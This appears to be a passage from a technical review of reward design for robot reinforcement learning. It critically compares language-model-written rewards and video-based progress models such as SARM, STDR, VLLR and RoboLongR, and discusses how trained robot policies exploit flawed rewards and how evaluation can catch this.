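ROSETTA's reported success rate of 87% may overstate how often the robot did what the person wanted. It is the average for the most successful policy after each comment, which may not be the policy the person chose. Only 73% of the chosen policies succeeded in at least half their attempts. The generated code also defines what counts as success, so if the system largely ignores a comment and returns the previous reward, the robot can score highly on the old goal.

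The language model can also turn a comment into a poor reward term. For the robot that moved too fast, the printed code subtracts 0.5 whenever the measured speed is above 0.02. The penalty is the same however far the speed exceeds this limit, so a robot that slows down but stays above it gets no more reward from this term. A squared penalty, like the one described earlier for force and jerk, would avoid this.

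The longer tasks provide little evidence about how the robot carries out a task, because the policy chose from ready-made movement skills and people could ask for changes only to where objects went. A result such as "apple in the left bin" is easier to check than "handle the apple gently". Under the rules, people were also supposed to tolerate some jitter and, in the shorter tasks, to avoid asking the robot to let go of objects, because releasing them was hard to learn.

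### Judging a trained policy

Before training, the engineer should list everything the instruction implies about how the task should be done and decide which items the simulator can measure. For the package, useful measurements include its maximum height, its speed when it reaches the target, and the fraction of its moving time that both hands are touching it. A program can calculate these for thousands of episodes. The engineer should keep at least one of them out of the reward and the search, so that no policy has been selected for doing well on it.

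The recording should continue for a few seconds after success. In the package task, the episode ends once the package is over the target, so a standard recording may not show the package hitting the floor.

RDA used three episodes per policy to choose rewards and five for the final scores. Scoring the same five videos four times, as Lee and colleagues did, makes the marks steadier but shows no new behaviour. The next table gives the number of random episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, assuming the viewer recognises it:

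| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 5 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Watching about 30 random episodes per policy is a reasonable start for a simulated tabletop task. If a fault could break something or hurt someone, the engineer should check hundreds, most of them with a program. The engineer should also watch the fastest successes, because throwing and other shortcuts tend to save time. Anyone who plans to retrain on the same reward should check policies from several seeds, since each may have learned to do the task differently.

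People should make the final judgement, preferably at least two who know the instruction but not which reward produced which video. ROSETTA's survey includes two good questions: whether the robot did what they asked, and whether it contradicted any part of the request. Comparing two videos side by side is often easier than scoring one out of five. Lee and colleagues rated videos singly because GPT could take only a limited number of images, and they contrast this with the paired comparisons in Muslimani and colleagues' (2025) work on measuring whether a reward matches a person's preferences. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 63% preference would be fairly clear, but 51% would be no evidence of a difference.

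A vision-language model can sort the videos first if the engineer has tested it on the same task. Prompt-to-Policy, a 2026 system, also uses such a model to judge trajectories. For the test, the engineer should mix good episodes with known bad ones, such as a throw, a kick and a push with the torso, and count how many of the bad ones the model identifies. The test should use the same number of images per query as the real evaluation. RDA gave GPT-5 20 images per query, and if these are spread evenly over a 500-step episode, a quick kick could fall in the 25 steps between two of them.

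The engineer should repeat this test on the policies that the search finally selects. RDA trains 40 policies for one HumanoidBench task, and a search of that size can select policies with faults that the model misses. A person should watch any episode in which the success signal, the measurements and the model's assessment conflict.

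## Staged rewards on real robots

A real robot has no access to the privileged state that the shoebox reward uses, such as the angle of the lid and the positions of both shoes. It has only cameras, joint sensors and sometimes touch sensors. A separate vision system could estimate the missing values, but its errors would feed directly into the reward, and a crumpled T-shirt has no single position to estimate.

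One solution is to do all the learning in simulation and move only the policy to the robot. A policy needs a reward only while it is learning, so the reward code doesn't have to run on the robot. Text2Reward and DrEureka both put policies on real robots this way. The engineer keeps a reward that people can read and test, and the policy can train for billions of steps without damaging any hardware. However, the policy may fail on the real robot if the simulator gets friction, contact or cloth wrong.

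The other solution is to keep the stages but train a network to estimate the current stage from camera images. The robot can then practise with the real objects, including ones that are hard to simulate. But nobody can check this reward by reading it, and a policy trained on it may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### From a simulated hand to a real one

In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) moved a policy from simulation to a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand has to turn an object around a chosen axis while holding it away from the palm, with the palm facing up or down. A reward for this task can draw on more than 70 simulator variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples.

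The team ran Eureka's search for five rounds, with four candidates per round. None of the five language models wrote a working reward with Eureka's original prompt, so the team changed the prompt in two ways.

Field and colleagues let the model scale the success bonus and the penalty for ending an episode early, without showing it the conditions that trigger them. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the model writes, but generated rewards differ widely in scale. Over a 600-step episode, a bonus of 10 would outweigh a reward of 0.01 per step, which totals 6, but would hardly matter next to a reward of 5 per step, which totals 3,000. They also listed the name and type of every variable in the function's first line, because the models often got these wrong.

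The table gives full turns per episode in simulation. Each figure is the best of five long training runs using the most promising of 100 generated rewards. The human-written reward reached 4.92 turns.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka's original | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| With variable list | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
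| With scalable bonus and penalty | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| With both | 5.46 | 5.38 | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.08 |

Every model needed the scalable bonus and penalty, and three of the five also needed the variable list. Even with both changes, the share of generated functions that ran ranged from 45% for Llama to 93% for DeepSeek.

To save computing time, the team tested each reward for 150 million steps and ran the full 8 billion only on the best. Testing 100 rewards this way takes 15 billion steps instead of 800 billion. But the short test covers less than 2% of full training, so it may reject a reward that is slow to show results.

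The best generated rewards used 5 to 12 variables and 24 to 43 lines of code, while the human-written reward used 66 variables and 111 lines. Policies trained with the generated rewards turned the object faster, but their episodes in simulation lasted 23 to 24 seconds instead of 27. An episode ends after 30 seconds, or earlier if the hand strays too far from the task, so the faster policies seem to have been slightly less secure.

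The policy trained in simulation still could not run on the real hand, because it needed the object's exact position and speed. The team therefore trained a second policy, the *student*, to copy the actions of the first, the *teacher*, using only touch and joint readings. The student ran on the real hand without further tuning. Field and colleagues report that, in trials with ten household objects, it rotated them faster and held them more stably than the policy trained with the human-written reward.

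This is good evidence that generated rewards can lead to useful behaviour on hardware. It is weaker evidence for long tasks, because the hand repeats one skill and the simulator sets a new target after each small rotation. In a task with different stages, the student would also have to infer the current stage from limited sensor data.

### Estimating progress from video

A common way to train an image-based reward is to label each frame of a demonstration by how much time has passed. This works badly for folding a T-shirt, because flattening it may take one attempt or several. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SARM* that the same flattened shirt could get a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

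For SARM, people mark where each stage of a demonstration begins and ends. The software then calculates the average share of time that each stage takes across all the demonstrations, and labels each frame as follows:

progress = total share of earlier stages + share of current stage × fraction of current stage completed

Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average and flattening it takes 60%. A frame halfway through flattening gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, however long that demonstration took.

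SARM learns these labels with two networks. The first predicts the current stage from recent images and joint angles. The second uses that prediction to estimate progress within the stage. The training data also includes clips that end by running backwards, so the model learns that progress can fall.

The team tested the model on 36 real attempts at folding a shirt: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. The table shows how many of each it classified correctly. ReWiND and VLC are earlier models that also estimate progress from video.

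| Reward model | Successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| SARM without reversed clips | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| ReWiND | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| VLC | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

All four models recognised every success, so a test with only successful attempts would not have distinguished them. The full test was also easier than real use, because the team set the boundary between partial success and failure at the median score of the unsuccessful attempts, which relied on knowing that half of them were partial successes.

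Chen and colleagues then used SARM to choose what a robot should imitate from 200 hours of demonstrations, giving more weight to moments when progress was rising. The robot folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 attempts and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. It succeeded only 1 and 0 times when it imitated all the data equally, and 6 and 3 times when the weights came from ReWiND's estimates. More accurate estimates helped, but the robot learned only from human actions, so it had little chance to discover behaviour that the model would wrongly score as progress.

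### One model for many tasks

SARM needs new stage labels for every task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the task-specific stages with 21 common actions, such as picking, pouring, folding and pressing, plus a category for anything else. They trained the stage estimator on 66 hours of video clips from 100 tasks. The network that estimates progress contains ten small sub-networks and uses two at a time, chosen partly by the current action, so folding cloth and inserting a plug can use different calculations.

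The stage estimator was right 85% of the time across ten test tasks, but accuracy ranged from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella. SARM2's average squared error in estimating progress was 0.020, compared with 0.036 for ReWiND and 0.107 for TOPReward, a general-purpose vision-language model. The abstract claims an 80% reduction in error over the strongest baselines. The reduction is about that large compared with TOPReward, but about 44% compared with ReWiND.

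Unlike SARM, SARM2 also rewarded a real robot for its own practice. The robot started from a policy trained on demonstrations. People spent two to three hours per task labelling about 100 of its attempts, marking each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. After the team updated the reward model with these labels, the robot practised over several rounds of up to 100 attempts each, with a person present only to reset the scene and watch for danger.

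| Policy | Fold flat shorts | Fold crumpled shorts | Clean a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| Before practice (trained on demonstrations with SARM2 rewards) | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| After practice, success reward only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| After practice, Robometer rewards | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| After practice, SARM2 rewards | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

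Robometer is a larger general-purpose reward model, which the team also adapted to these tasks. SARM2 did better than Robometer in all three comparisons, but no single lead is large enough to rule out chance. The improvement from 58% to 100% on shorts reported in the abstract applies only to flat shorts. With crumpled shorts, Chen and colleagues found that the reward often stayed constant or became noisy during the first attempts at flattening, so the robot got little guidance when guidance was most needed.

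### Finding stages without labelling them by hand

A vision-language model can do some of the labelling. In STDR, the system behind the staged formula (k + p)/K, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3 a task description and sample frames from expert videos and asked it to mark the stages. They then trained smaller networks to recognise the stage and estimate progress, so Qwen3 wasn't needed during practice. Some of Qwen3's stage boundaries may be wrong, but the smaller networks only have to learn the general order of the stages.

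They trained policies from scratch on 14 simulated tasks, using 30 demonstrations of each to build the reward. The table gives results for three ManiSkill tasks:

| Training | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 96% | 94% | 63% |
| Hand-written reward using privileged state | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Imitation of the same demonstrations | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| Success reward only | 0% | 0% | 1% |

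STDR matched the hand-written reward on the two tasks without a grasp but was far behind on the third, which requires one. A grasp may change only a few pixels, while the hand-written reward can use the simulator's data on whether the fingers are touching the cube. STDR also used the simulator's success signal to give the final reward of 1, and a real robot would need a person or another detector to provide that signal.

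STDR's real-robot evaluation only scored recorded videos. Its rewards rose steadily on successful attempts and stayed low on failures, such as dropping the object, while two earlier image-based rewards kept giving the failures high scores. This result is encouraging, but the videos came from people demonstrating successes and failures, not from a policy trained to raise its score.

VLLR, introduced in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), starts with a policy that can already do some household tasks in simulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet splits the instruction into stages, using a list of the rooms and objects in the house. Amazon's Nova Pro then estimates the robot's progress from camera images. These estimates train the *value function*, a network that predicts future reward and helps the algorithm judge each action. Querying Nova Pro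 at every step is slow, so VLLR does this only for the first 200,000 of 20 to 50 million training steps.

For the rest of training, the policy gets a reward of 10 for success and a small reward at each step for being certain about its next action:

certainty = −(1/n) × sum of log(n × probability of each action)

The robot has n = 20 possible actions. If all of them are equally likely, certainty is 0. If one has a probability of 81% and the others 1% each, certainty is about 1.39, which earns 0.139 after weighting. Ignoring the discount, 72 such steps are worth as much as finishing the task. A policy could therefore gain reward by becoming more confident without getting better at the task. Yong and colleagues found that performance collapsed when certainty was weighted too heavily.

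| Task | Starting policy | Success reward only (FLaRe) | VLLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 14.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Pick up a visible object | 90.1% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Visit every room | 40.5% | 60.9% | 68.3% |

VLLR's headline gain of 56 percentage points over the starting policy is on the task of finding and picking up an object. FLaRe, an earlier method that uses only the success reward, gains 51 points on the same task. Yong and colleagues report that VLLR beats earlier reinforcement learning methods by up to 5 points on familiar tasks, although their results show a 7.4-point lead on the task of visiting every room. On two unfamiliar tasks, VLLR led FLaRe by about 10 points and 1 point.

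The success reward worked here because the starting policy already finished some of the tasks, so it didn't need random movement to earn its first reward. VLLR still relies on privileged state, including a complete list of rooms and objects that wouldn't be available in a real home.

### Credit for a stage the robot skipped

A closed drawer looks the same from outside whether or not it holds an object. If the task is to open the drawer, put something inside and close it, a robot that closes an empty drawer leaves a scene that looks finished. Reward code could check the object's position, but an image-based model has to use earlier images to tell whether the object went in.

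Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLongR*, trained a reward model to do this. The team, which overlaps with RoboHorizon's, cut demonstrations into segments and reordered some of them. In a reordered video, the robot might open the drawer, close it, and only then place the object. The model learns to give zero from the first misplaced segment onwards. It also has a memory that keeps information from earlier frames that are no longer in view.

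To test it, the team took 180 correct demonstrations and made a version of each with segments in the wrong order. RoboLongR scored the correct version higher in 90% of pairs and ReWiND in 55%, where chance would give 50%. A model might pass this test by detecting the sudden jump where two segments join, so the team also replaced segments with matching ones from other demonstrations, which creates a jump but keeps the order. RoboLongR's average score fell by only 0.05 for these videos, compared with 0.40 for those in the wrong order. The jump therefore probably doesn't explain most of the drop, although the joins in the two sets of videos were not exactly alike.

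The model also helped policies learn. On 18 long RLBench tasks, policies trained by imitation succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. Further training raised this to 22.6% with ReWiND's rewards and 31.8% with RoboLongR's. RoboLongR's lead was 14.2 points on tasks with a strict order, such as storing an object in a drawer, and 4.2 points on tasks with a flexible order, such as setting a table. Leaving out the swapped segments lowered its average success to 24.3%, the largest drop from removing any one component.

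The researchers trained policies for four tasks on a real arm, with ten demonstrations each, followed by 120 practice episodes. The judge did not know which method had produced each video.

| Task | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Store an object in a drawer | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wipe a board | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Stack cups and put them in a basket | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Build an arch from three blocks | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
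| Total | 10 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The difference in the totals is fairly clear. But the team does not report how well the robot did on these tasks after imitation alone, so we can't tell how much of the success came from practice.

Teaching a strict order can also penalise good behaviour. A robot may put either shoe in a box first, or correct a mistake by reopening a drawer it closed too early. Such sequences score zero in the swapped videos if they don't match the demonstration. STDR has a related limit because it assumes a task's stages always come in roughly the same order.

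### False positives and how policies use them

Even a low rate of false successes can distort training when the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose a model labels every success correctly but also labels 5% of failures as successes. If the robot succeeds in half its attempts, about 5% of the labelled successes are false. If it succeeds in 1%, about 83% are false, so the policy is rewarded mostly for failed attempts.

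Yang and colleagues saw a policy exploit such an error in simulation. Their system uses a small network to check for a stable grasp before moving to the next stage. When they removed this check from two tasks, the reward moved to the next stage as soon as the gripper was close to the object. The robot often went to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. Restoring the check improved learning on both tasks.

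A single false reading can also leave later progress unrewarded. VLLR's progress reward counts only improvements on the highest estimate so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the false third estimate earns a reward of 0.8, and real progress earns nothing more until it passes 0.9. Yong and colleagues therefore ignore any estimate that is much higher than the median of its neighbours, which is 0.15 for the third estimate here. This removes brief errors, but if Nova Pro mistakes a box for a laptop for as long as the box is in view, the neighbouring estimates will be wrong too and the error will remain.

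Training a robot further with a poor image-based reward can make it perform worse than imitation alone. In RoboLongR, average success fell from 7.8% after imitation to 2.9% after further training with LIV, an earlier model that compares images with text. RoboLongR rescaled LIV's scores within each attempt so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, which gave even a hopeless attempt a moment with a perfect score. This rescaling may have caused some of the drop.

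RoboLongR's own reward has the same problem with episode endings as the shoebox reward. At every step, the robot receives a reward equal to its estimated progress, from 0 to 1, and success ends the episode without a bonus. With 400 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that waits at an estimate of 0.6 collects about 59, while one that finishes at the next step gets at most 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour prolonging an unfinished attempt. The policies improved anyway, perhaps because they started from demonstrations and practised for only 200,000 steps per task in simulation. Longer training could make waiting more common. Rewarding changes in progress, as VLLR does, would remove most of the incentive to wait, and potential-based shaping with a separate success reward would remove it entirely.

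### When the policy leaves the training data

A reward model learns from a fixed set of videos, but the policy keeps changing. As the policy tries new movements, it reaches situations that the reward model has never seen, where the model's estimates are least reliable.

STDR gives less reward in unfamiliar situations. If a network trained to reconstruct expert images reconstructs the current images poorly, STDR returns to the first stage. It also compares the current image features with those from demonstrations and reduces the reward for progress as they diverge. This limits the reward a policy can gain from strange behaviour, but it also discourages new and better ways of doing the task.

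RoboLongR instead corrects the reward model during training. It flags any failed attempt in which estimated progress rose above 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, it adjusts the model to give lower scores throughout all three. Average success in simulation was 31.8% with this correction and 28.4% without it. The method can't identify where an attempt went wrong, so it also lowers the scores for stages the robot completed properly. A policy that waits at an estimated progress of 0.6 never triggers the correction because it stays below the threshold.

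SARM2's human labels are more precise because they apply to individual segments. In the whiteboard task, the robot sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand, so the board tilted with every stroke. The letters still came off, so a model that based its score only on the writing would have rewarded this grip. People labeled these segments as adjustment, which gets no reward, and after further training the robot stopped using the grip. No demonstration had shown it, so the team could only have found the problem by watching the robot's own attempts.

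The team chose to label attempts by the weakest policy because they contained the widest range of mistakes. It labelled them only once, so the reward model may miss new mistakes that appear after several rounds of practice. Two other safeguards in the training are a penalty for moving far from the original policy and a separate reward based on whether the whole attempt succeeded. In training on demonstrations alone, adding the success reward raised the results from 5 to 7 of 12 on flat shorts and from 9 to 10 of 20 on the whiteboard, but made no difference on crumpled shorts. Gains this small could be due to chance. The team reports no similar test of the penalty.

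If the practice continues for longer, an engineer could label a small sample of attempts from every round, including both random attempts and failed ones with high estimated progress. If the average estimate rises between rounds while the success rate in the random sample stays the same, the reward model needs new labels before the robot practises further.
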